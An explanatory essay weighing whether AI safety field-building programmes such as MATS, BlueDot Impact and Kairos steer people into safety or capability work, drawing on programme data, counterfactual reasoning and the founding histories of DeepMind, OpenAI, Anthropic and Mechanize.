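# Does AI safety community-building produce safety researchers or capability researchers?

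## The routes into AI safety work and the question about them

AI safety community-building, also called field-building or capacity-building, is organised work to bring people into the effort to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. It includes university clubs, online courses, forums, conferences, careers advice and paid research fellowships. Its organisers are mostly concerned with very large risks, such as an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests or one that helps someone make a biological weapon. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on such dangers, so a programme that redirects a few hundred careers can change the field a good deal. People disagree about the direction of that change, because the skills that help make AI safer also help make it more powerful, and the companies that build the most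 powerful systems hire for both purposes.

### Safety work, capability work and frontier labs

Safety work is research or policy work whose main aim is to prevent harm from advanced AI. One researcher may test whether a new model will help with a cyberattack before its maker releases it. Another may study the numbers inside a model to find out how it arrives at its answers, work known as interpretability. People disagree about where the field ends. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the simplest definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would cover work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, which people in the field often treat as marginal or as something else altogether. The programmes at issue focus mostly on catastrophic risks, so a narrower definition centred on those risks is the relevant one for asking where their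 alumni go.

Capability work aims mainly to make AI systems more powerful or more useful, for example by training a larger model on more data or designing a better network architecture.

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. All three employ people on both safety and capability work. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers guide 80,000 Hours identifies some jobs there that directly target catastrophic risk, including technical safety research, writing the company's rules for releasing models, and protecting those models from theft. It also judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up progress towards more powerful systems. Knowing only that a person works at OpenAI is therefore not enough to tell which kind of work they do. Some critics think that even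 the safety research at these companies does more harm than good (*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*).

Safety and capability research draw on the same training. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a language model will deceive its users has to load the model, alter how it learns, run many experiments on expensive chips and tell real effects from noise. An engineer who wants the model to write better code does much the same work. MATS, a safety research fellowship, selects for many of these shared skills. For its main technical track in summer 2026, it based half of an applicant's score on research skill, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Half of the technical mark was for machine-learning engineering, and the rest was for software engineering and mathematics. MATS also asked about motivation and favoured experience close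 to the research on offer, but a team that trains larger models could use most of the same formula unchanged.

The results of the work can also serve both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Researchers widely regard this as an alignment technique, meaning a way to get an AI system to do what people intend. 80,000 Hours notes that it has arguably sped up the field too, because a model that does what people want is a better product, and people build on it.

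In most industries, the people who build a technology and the people who worry about its harms are different people with different employers. Astral Codex Ten's satirical post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* describes an oil industry organized like AI, in which Exxon does "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace does "fossil fuel safety", and everybody goes to the same parties. When it was published, two of the biggest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone at such a company can move between safety and capabilities work without changing employers.

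### The usual route

People commonly discover AI safety through a book, a blog or a friend. They find an open group (a club, reading group or forum that almost anyone interested can join) and take an introductory course. Some then apply to a selective programme, which scores applicants and rejects many of them, and look for a job afterwards.

Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, went through most of this. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) recounts that he got a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to human survival, when he arrived at Harvard, and joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He then attended a long workshop in California and a bootcamp in interpretability, and applied for an internship at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. He took over as director of Harvard's AI safety club,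 worked with another research group and applied to the labs, and several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI. Wu thinks it mattered a great deal that older students picked him out early and kept pressing him to apply for things.

The later stages depend on the earlier ones. In 2026, ML4Good, which runs bootcamps in Europe and elsewhere, looked for applicants who had already taken a first step, such as a course, university group events or a lot of reading, and who wanted to move on to a fellowship, job or project. This sequence is fairly new. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, divides its history into three periods. Up to 2016, there was little beyond writing that argued for the work. Between 2016 and 2021, early enthusiasts built groups, a course and the first fellowships. From 2022, when AI drew wide attention, those programmes were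 ready to take in newcomers.

A handful of organisations run much of the route:

- 80,000 Hours offers free careers advice with a focus on advanced AI, through a website, a podcast, one-to-one calls and a job board.
- BlueDot Impact's *About us* describes free online courses that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and have since taught more than 10,000 people.
- MATS runs a ten-week fellowship in Berkeley and London in which established researchers, some of them from frontier labs, mentor newcomers.
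- Kairos supports AI safety groups at universities, nearly 100 of them about a year after its founding in 2024, and runs SPAR, a remote mentoring programme for research.
- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, pays for work at all four.

Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which she says gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, about a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. In 2026 it committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, which had three employees that January.

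The number of people drops sharply along the route. BlueDot Impact has trained roughly 10,000 people and says that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well, a single-digit percentage. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 of them, or one in eighteen, got an offer.

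When Kairos began, it expected its strongest participants to need one to three years before they did useful work. It now estimates five to nine months, and attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs.

The labs have also started to recruit for themselves. In a round that closed on November 22, 2026, Anthropic invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a paid residency of six weeks to six months, at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. By comparison, a fellow at MATS receives $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a computing budget. Anthropic sought people who want to work full-time on making AI safe and beneficial, and did not require a background in machine learning. Its stated goal for the residency is a little broader, since by the end every resident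 should be able to continue in AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

### The dispute

The argument for all this spending is that people can add more to AI safety by recruiting others than by working on it alone. Someone who spends a whole career on AI safety contributes one career, but if they take a little time to bring in an equally talented friend, the total comes close to two. Bergal, whose team funds this kind of recruiting, calls this the multiplier effect. She thinks it is strong enough that many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others. She grants that such work can do harm, for instance by giving power to people who go on to make things worse, but expects the benefits to outweigh the harm substantially.

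Critics accept that the programmes influence people's careers but doubt that they lead people to the right jobs. In 2023, MATS summarised and then answered the complaint that programmes encourage talented people who end up advancing capabilities, adding to the hype and speed of AI. A reader later raised the same worry when Kairos announced its $50 million, asking how it would ensure that the people it trains do not help AI companies move faster. Scholars outside the movement have also noticed how widely its members are spread. A talk abstract from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes them as dispersed throughout the tech industry, academia and policy organisations, and identifies careers advice and web forums as one of the community's core sites.

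Community-building could also take people away from capability work. A graduate student in machine learning who planned to train larger models at a lab might hear the arguments about risk and go into safety research instead. If enough alumni are like that, the programmes leave the labs' capability teams with fewer people. But if most alumni would otherwise have become physicists or traders, the programmes may be adding people to those teams, even if most alumni go into safety.

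In 2023 MATS believed that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, because the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. That is plausible, but it would reduce the program's benefit as well as its harm. MATS also said that it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety channels, and that its scholars generally came from those circles. If they were going to work in AI anyway and already cared about its risks, many of them would probably have worked on AI safety without MATS. The intake may have changed since then. In 2026 MATS says that it looks for talent that traditional pipelines overlook, and that it welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning. If it admits more such people, its 2023 argument will apply to a smaller share of its scholars.

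### Why job counts are not effects

According to MATS, 80% of the alumni who finished the fellowship before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Measuring the programme's effect would also require knowing what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

Suppose that some years after a programme, 64 of its 100 alumni do safety work, 8 do capability work and 28 do something else. The table compares those jobs with two invented scenarios for what the same 100 people would have done without the programme.

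| | Safety work | Capability work | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs the alumni hold | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Jobs without the programme, case A | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| Effect of the programme, case A | +14 | −6 | −8 |
| Jobs without the programme, case B | 34 | 2 | 64 |
| Effect of the programme, case B | +30 | +6 | −36 |

In case A, most of the alumni would have worked in AI anyway, and the programme added 14 safety workers and took 6 people out of capability work. In case B, most of them were heading for other professions, and the programme added 30 safety workers and 6 capability workers. Looking up where the alumni work gives only the top row, which is identical in both cases. A critic who cites the 8 capability workers as proof that the programme moved people into capability work would be wrong in case A. In case B, a defender who cites the ratio of eight safety workers to each capability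 worker would overlook the 6 people the programme did move there.

Perhaps the programme changed nothing, and 64 would have gone into safety work and 8 into capability work without it. The top row would then come entirely from a selection effect, meaning that the programme attracted or picked people who were already headed for those outcomes. A fellowship that takes one applicant in eighteen, and asks each applicant about motivation, would probably have impressive alumni even if it taught them nothing. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence of an effect, though this doesn't show that the fellowship teaches nothing.

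The organisations know about the problem. Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, but concedes that it is harder to be sure how many would have done so anyway. It credits itself with a large fraction of them, partly because many had dealt with no other programme in the field and partly because of surveys taken before and after its programmes. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a student who met only Kairos might otherwise have signed up for a BlueDot course the following month.

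The counterfactual is sometimes easier to believe for an individual. Neel Nanda, now a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had been fairly sure he would go into finance and came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Contact with groups in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships turned him towards AI safety. If he is right, he belongs among the people in case B who would have done something else. But Bergal says she chose the stories she published to give a flavour of the evidence, and a few memorable careers cannot supply the data missing for a whole cohort.

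Filling in those rows would still leave the problem of displacement, the share of a new hire's contribution that would have been made anyway because someone equally good would have filled the post. Attempts to fill in the missing rows draw on the histories of the frontier labs, surveys of people in the field and of programme alumni, public career records and employers' accounts. They could also use comparisons between admitted and rejected programme applicants.

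## Why exposure to AI risk could lead people either way

A student in a reading group may hear that advanced AI might be catastrophic and decide to help prevent that, while another in the same group may hear that advanced AI is coming soon and decide to help build it. Either could happen in several ways, most of which have implications that researchers could test.

### What arguments do to beliefs

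On the simplest account, people hear an argument, believe it and act on it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the step from hearing to believing on 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. They then read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about powerful technology. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking the misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it did not mention human-level AI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and responses to the four passages were similar.

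This is only weak evidence that arguments have no effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading took less than five minutes, and Field did not follow up to see whether any change lasted. A first-year student who argues about AI every week for a semester may respond quite differently from a researcher who skims an extract.

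Believing that a problem is serious also doesn't lead most people to change jobs. More than three quarters of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet fewer than one in ten worked in AI safety. If AI safety groups change people's careers, they probably do so largely through what they offer besides arguments.

### How a group could lead someone into safety work

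A group can tell people that the field exists. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he had no idea that anyone was working on this. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he describes meeting people at Harvard who were working on it as "really counterfactual". If his case is typical, universities without a group should produce fewer safety researchers from students who are just as worried. But if those students find the field by themselves a year later, a group would only have saved them a year. Now that AI is constantly in the news, students probably find the field by themselves more often than they did when Nadeau was a student.

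Friends can make an unusual career seem normal. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, had assumed that superintelligence would not come in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and thinks that being around smart people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one. Catherine Brewer, who met similar people at Oxford, thinks they may have sped her up by about six months. If they are right, the effect on Brewer was worth much less, because it changed only her timing and not her direction. Friends also choose each other, so those who go into safety together may have been alike before they met. An organiser could test whether friends influence career choice by assigning new members to discussion groups at random and checking whether those who sat with committed members went into safety more often.

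Mentors teach newcomers how to do research and vouch for them. Kaufman talked to Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at a student retreat, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, credits attention from established people with making him feel that he in particular had something to contribute. References seem to matter in formal selection too. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that a reference from an AI safety organisation was associated with a 12.4% increase in the chance that a mentor would rank an applicant for a place. Stronger applicants presumably get better references, so some of that increase reflects the applicants' strength. A cleaner test would compare people with equally good work, with and without a reference from inside the field.

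Grants can ease the money worries that keep people out of safety work. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He had prepared for safety work through a master's and a PhD in machine learning, but worried that it might be financially irresponsible and might not offer a stable career. A personal grant meant, in his words, that "there was no excuse anymore". It also showed him that somebody else thought he was good enough to fund. If money is the obstacle, we would expect most people who narrowly miss a grant to stay in their old jobs. If they instead do the same research in their evenings and move into safety work a little later anyway, money was less of an obstacle than it felt.

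### How the same group could lead someone into capability work

The argument that AI could be catastrophic includes the claim that it will be immensely powerful. A student who accepts that claim but doubts the danger might see a frontier lab as the most exciting place to work. Another might accept both the power and the danger and conclude that careful people should build it first, reasoning that figures in the history of the labs. One could estimate how common these paths are by asking capability researchers where they first came to take powerful AI seriously and counting how many name a safety group or writer.

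Bergal expects such effects to be much smaller in the future than in the past, because AI attracts so much interest and money from people who have never thought about catastrophic risk. This is convincing for the first student, who no longer needs a safety club to learn that AI will be a big deal. It's less convincing for the second, because a group concerned with risk could well lead him to believe that careful people should win the race.

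Safety training could also help people get capability jobs. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, the benefits they named most often were research skill, a stronger résumé, professional connections and a reference from their mentor. All of these would also help someone apply to a team that trains larger models. This matters if alumni get capability jobs that labs would not have given them before the programme.

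The pay and prestige of the labs can also affect what people choose to study long before they apply for a job. *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that commercial incentives channel idealistic energy towards safety work that also helps build products. It gives interpretability as an example, since better tools for looking inside a model could help a lab improve it. One reader who replied thinks that such incentives explain only a small part of interpretability's popularity, and that people like the subject because they can define a project clearly and find out quickly whether it is working, which is not true of most alignment research. If incentives are the main reason, newcomers' interests should follow changes in the labs' hiring, whereas interpretability should be just as popular among students who would never work at a lab if the main reason is that its projects are easier to define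 and test.

Some people will spend a year learning machine learning for a safety job and fail to get one. They still need an income, and AI companies want their skills. MATS alone turned away about 2,000 people in its summer 2026 round. Many rejected applicants try again. In that round, 567 applicants had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. These figures don't cover what happened to the people who gave up, who may have taken capability jobs instead.

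MATS has made this outcome less likely for the people it admits. About 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, and MATS now pays them $7,680 a month for a further 6 to 12 months. It is also launching a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. In 2023, MATS said it would still consider alumni who went back to industry a success if they gained skills for a later alignment job. That could be right, but people who stay in capabilities permanently could give the same reason for going. Counting how many have returned to alignment after five years would help test the claim.

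The last route is a transfer between teams within a lab. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, labs rely heavily on their own engineers to fill jobs that put safety measures into practice, because those engineers already know the company's systems. An outsider who wants such a job might therefore do best to join as an ordinary engineer and transfer. The transfer may take a year or never happen, and until then the person is doing capability work. Safety researchers can also move to product teams that need their skills or offer them a promotion. Finding out which move is more common would take a record of who was on which team and when.

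### The filters MATS described in 2023

In its 2023 reply to critics, MATS cited its scholars' backgrounds, its recruitment through safety channels, its lower pay than industry, and an application that demanded serious engagement with safety. All four are reasonable filters, but some could have had much more effect than others, and MATS has since loosened some of them.

The claim that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway depends on what "in AI" means, since the phrase covers both improving a retailer's recommendations and training the next frontier model. In the same reply, MATS dismissed most capability research as pointless, giving image generation as an example. If that's correct, a scholar who would have spent a career on image generation but uses the fellowship to join a frontier lab's training team has done real damage by MATS's own standard, even though he was "in AI" all along.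 The fact that scholars were already in the field rules out this harm only if the programme doesn't change how good their capability jobs are. Checking this would require data on which AI jobs similar applicants took when they did not get in.

MATS was already recruiting more widely when it wrote. For its summer 2023 cohort, it had added a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected somewhat weaker applicants as a result, but had not yet seen many people arrive that way. By 2026 it was advertising well outside the AI safety community, sending *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) to a mailing list for discrete mathematicians and a similar notice to a list for linguists.

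The entry requirements have changed too. In 2023 scholars needed background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course in AI safety, but applicants now need no prior AI safety experience, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by a fellow who got into a stream run by OpenAI's safety team in 2026 with no machine-learning or safety experience on his or her résumé. So this part of the 2023 reply no longer describes MATS's policy, though the weight of references from safety organisations suggests that insiders still have an advantage. Looser recruitment has an upside for MATS as well as drawbacks, because the programme is much more likely to change the career of a mathematician who had never heard of the field than that of somebody who reads its forums every day.

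MATS still pays far less than a lab will pay, even for safety research. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the summer 2023 programme, on the advice of alumni. In summer 2026 it offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it is offering $1,600 a week, which brings the rate back to $40 an hour. Anthropic's own safety fellowship pays $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*.

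It is less clear that low pay keeps out the people it is meant to keep out. Twelve weeks on a modest stipend, plus housing and meals, is a small sacrifice for somebody who expects it to lead to a job at a frontier lab. It is a much larger sacrifice for a 40-year-old engineer with children, who may care about the risks just as much. If the stipend filtered for motivation, fellows who gave up the most income to attend should be the least likely to end up in capability work. MATS could check this by asking applicants what they earn.

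MATS told the linguists that it "only takes 1-2 hours to apply", which seems like a low barrier, although applicants who advance have more to do. In summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth and 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth.

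The difference is real but modest. When one applicant had been ranked by a mentor and another had not, the ranked applicant had the higher risk score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had listed was barely better than chance, at 53%. The main score for research, technical and soft skills reached 82%, according to MATS (2026), partly because MATS used that score to decide who advanced. The risk question also measures whether people know the expected answer, and someone can know it without caring about the risk. MATS's analysts mention an internal memo that argues for filtering harder on commitment to safety, so at least one person close to the programme thinks the present filter is too weak.

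An open group has no application form, references or mentors who rank people. Its only filter is whether someone wants to spend an evening a week talking about AI risk. Most members of a university club have not settled on a career, so nobody can say that they were going into AI anyway. Open groups therefore cannot use MATS's reply as a defence. But they also offer less to a future capability researcher. A club that discusses essays over dinner passes on beliefs and friendships, but very little engineering. The risk of producing capability researchers rises when the club starts to run coding bootcamps and arrange introductions at the labs, because it then offers the same skills and contacts as a selective programme to anyone who turns up.

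### Habryka's incentive test

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he argued that some community-building is predictably extremely good for the world and some predictably extremely bad. When asked how to tell them apart, he offered a rough test based on where a programme sends people. It is a bad sign if the programme mostly sends them to places with incentives to build more powerful AI or gain personal power, and a good sign if they end up in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on, and to be accurate about it. He called this the best short version he had.

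The test has several advantages. It doesn't require programmes to judge a 22-year-old's sincerity, which they are not very good at. It also accounts for the fact that people change. Someone may join a lab to make AI safe, but for the next ten years the lab will decide which work earns a bonus, a promotion or a larger team, and its staff will tend to find reasons to believe in that work. A programme can also apply the test without waiting to see how its alumni's careers turn out.

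But incentives vary within a company. An employee who tests whether a model can help make a weapon may earn promotion by finding that it can. According to the same account of hiring inside the labs, only people who work there can study how to make a model safer without making it worse at everything else. Habryka could fairly reply that anyone with shares in the company gains when it pulls ahead, whatever their job title. But that argument concerns how strong the incentives are, which may differ between teams.

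The test also measures only where people end up, not where they were headed before. Suppose ten students have accepted offers to train larger models at a frontier lab, and a programme persuades them to join the lab's safety team instead. The programme would fail the test because it sent ten people to a frontier lab, even though it took ten people out of capability work.

Independent organisations can have awkward incentives too. Another commenter on the same post expects a lot of new AI safety funding to come from Anthropic donors, and an institute that depends on those donations has some reason to soften its criticism of the company. The good half of the test also depends on a view about what the world is short of. Somebody who thinks the main shortage is public understanding will naturally favour jobs that involve explaining things. Somebody who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a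 very capable system will want many of the best people working on that, and may accept worse incentives to get them access to the models.

Habryka says he is happy to register predictions about which classes of programme will turn out well or badly, though he expects plenty of exceptions within each class. Registered predictions would make the test much easier to assess. He and a few people who disagree with him could sort the existing programmes now, write down how many alumni of each they expect to be in capability work in five years, and then check whose predictions were closer.

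## The founding of the frontier labs as evidence

The best historical evidence that worrying about AI can speed it up comes from the founding of the frontier labs. On February 3, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do anything a human brain can do. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known people warning that such a machine could kill everyone. In the same tweet, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside the mainstream, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". *The end is nigh* (Alton) quotes part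 of the same remark.

Altman's tweet was more than a compliment. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed him and his peers for the coming end of the human race, and Smoking Robot reads the tweet as a retort. Yudkowsky thinks the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, so he would hardly welcome credit for it. The claim about DeepMind has good independent support, while the claim about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word.

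### DeepMind

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reports that in 2010 Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build AGI. All three had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his venture capital firm put £1.4 million into their company, DeepMind, and became its first major backer. Thiel and Yudkowsky had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by MIRI, together in 2006.

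About two years after that investment, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. An argument about the danger of AI had led him to fund its development.

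Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had a similar conversion. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) recounts that he was sceptical about AI risk until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at an airport restaurant in March 2009. He later invested in DeepMind and joined its board, on the theory that his money would "displace money that doesn't care". His fund joined only the second and third investment rounds, so it ended up with about 1% of the company.

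These links are well documented, but the claim that DeepMind would not have existed without them is an inference. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. He was so determined that he might have reached Thiel another way or found another investor, though there were few to find. According to Fortune (2025), Altman has said that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he wanted to start an AGI effort, and DeepMind had been seeking money four years earlier.

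The shortage of money ended fairly soon for anyone who was good at neural networks. In the fall of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto published a striking result in image recognition and then auctioned themselves. Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid the price up to $44 million before Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google. By the end of that year, Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind. These companies saw that the technology was valuable without Yudkowsky's help. His introduction may therefore have given DeepMind a head start of two or three years, but it would have moved the field as a whole forward by less.

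The founders' worries also affected the terms of DeepMind's sale. They insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Their concern was evidently sincere enough for them to accept the lower offer. However, Musk attended the ethics board's first meeting in 2015 and came away with no control over the company.

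### OpenAI

Metz and colleagues trace OpenAI to a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, looked forward to humans merging with intelligent machines, and Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI.

However, the plan predated the party. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a message of May 25, 2015, in which Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a structure in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it. The quarrel with Page may have hardened Musk's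 resolve, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

Altman's email is an early case of the belief that careful people should build powerful AI first, and about as direct as evidence of a founder's motive gets. But Altman and Musk were partly worried about Google itself. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and two months later he explained that they had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI out of the hands of any one company or person. People can fear a monopoly without having read Yudkowsky, and Altman did not mention him in the May email. Altman's tweet is some evidence, since he presumably knows what influenced him, but it is one man's recollection, written more than seven years later in the middle of an argument.

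People who worried about AI risk also objected to OpenAI. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the emails warned Musk that sharing AI research openly might increase the danger, and sent him a critical post from the blog Slate Star Codex. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

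The mission helped with recruitment too. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped the goal would matter more to the best people in the field. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers. He reported that his team felt great and was saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI still raised each founding member's salary by $100,000. Two labs whose founders feared what AI might do were now bidding against each other for the same researchers. At first, such bidding mostly moves existing researchers between labs, but it also shows every able student in the field which jobs pay the most.

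In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Coefficient Giving, joined OpenAI's board. This links OpenAI to today's community-building but does not help explain its founding. OpenAI had already existed for more than a year, and Musk had offered to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors did not provide.

### Anthropic

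Of the three, Anthropic has the closest ties to AI-risk circles. Dario Amodei, who had connections to effective altruism, led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI and disliked the company's commercial deal with Microsoft. He and other researchers tried and failed to persuade the board to remove Altman, then left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, attributes the split to a fundamental disagreement about how seriously to take the risk that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei's sister Daniela, who helped found the company, married Karnofsky.

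Tallinn had met Amodei through MIRI. He got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also invested.

It is fairly clear that there would be no Anthropic without concern about AI risk, but much less clear that AI would have developed more slowly. The founders were already building the largest language models at OpenAI, and most of them would probably have continued there or at another lab. Any acceleration came from having two companies compete instead of one. Tallinn recognized this at the time, telling Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety but that "this is proliferation". He also said that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but held it back over safety concerns,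 which suggests that the new competitor did not always increase the pace.

By April 2023 Tallinn had decided that his plan had failed. Anthropic and the other labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems. He rejects the suggestion that AI would have arrived much later if he had kept his money. But he accepts that the criticism is fair if one treats his choice as a policy that many like-minded investors follow, since their combined money could make a difference that his alone did not.

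Community-building may also have sped up AI through the research that safety-minded people did inside the labs. *Gods and Demons* lists scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback as projects that began as AI safety work and later brought OpenAI its commercial success. Scaling laws describe how predictably a model improves with more data and computing power, so companies could use them to estimate what they would gain by spending more. Other researchers might have discovered these laws soon afterwards. But if the chapter is right about how these projects started, a history limited to founders and investors understates the movement's influence on capabilities.

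According to the same chapter, a growing AI safety community added to Anthropic's staff and replenished OpenAI's safety teams in 2021 and 2022. Annual funding for AI safety research backed by effective altruists passed $100 million in both years, more than double its average over the previous seven years. Of everything in the labs' history, this recruitment most resembles what fellowships and university clubs do now. The hiring alone doesn't show what work the recruits went on to do, and *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that competition pushes even safety jobs towards serving the product.

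### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize, a start-up that aims for the "full automation of all work". Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu had co-founded the research group Epoch AI in 2022 and that other Epoch employees left too. Bergal lists Epoch among the larger organisations that do technical or policy work on AI safety, so by her classification people went from a safety organisation to Mechanize.

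Mechanize differs from the three labs, whose founders said they were building AI partly because they feared what would happen if others did. Mechanize's stated aim is automation. If Epoch contributed to its founding, it probably did so by giving the founders expertise, a reputation and contact with one another, as a fellowship might. But Epoch studies how fast AI is advancing, and that subject attracts people who are eager for AI as well as people who are afraid of it. Some of Epoch's staff may already have been enthusiasts when they arrived. We would need to know what they thought about automation before they joined to tell whether they were.

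### The argument over who gets the blame

In March 2026, a reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all results of community-building, loosely construed, and that if they count, its record to date is probably strongly negative. The reader was not sure that they should count.

Habryka answered that anyone who counts the harms that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The benefits include the movement's long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and its position as one of the few places people turn to for advice on what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the acceleration, but also found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect is negative.

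Bergal was more confident. Her post counted the actions of the convicted crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried among the movement's substantial negatives. She doubted that the movement had sped up powerful AI enough to prevent much useful preparation. She argued that without the movement, society would face the same risks with less awareness of them, and she expects little further acceleration.

Habryka's rule works well for judging the movement as a whole. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because the harms and benefits can occur separately. If Yudkowsky had written everything he wrote but never introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Tallinn had funded only research outside the labs, most of the benefits on Habryka's list would still have occurred. Bergal compares the real world with one that has no movement, which makes the movement look better than it would if compared with a version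 of itself that had stayed out of founding and funding labs.

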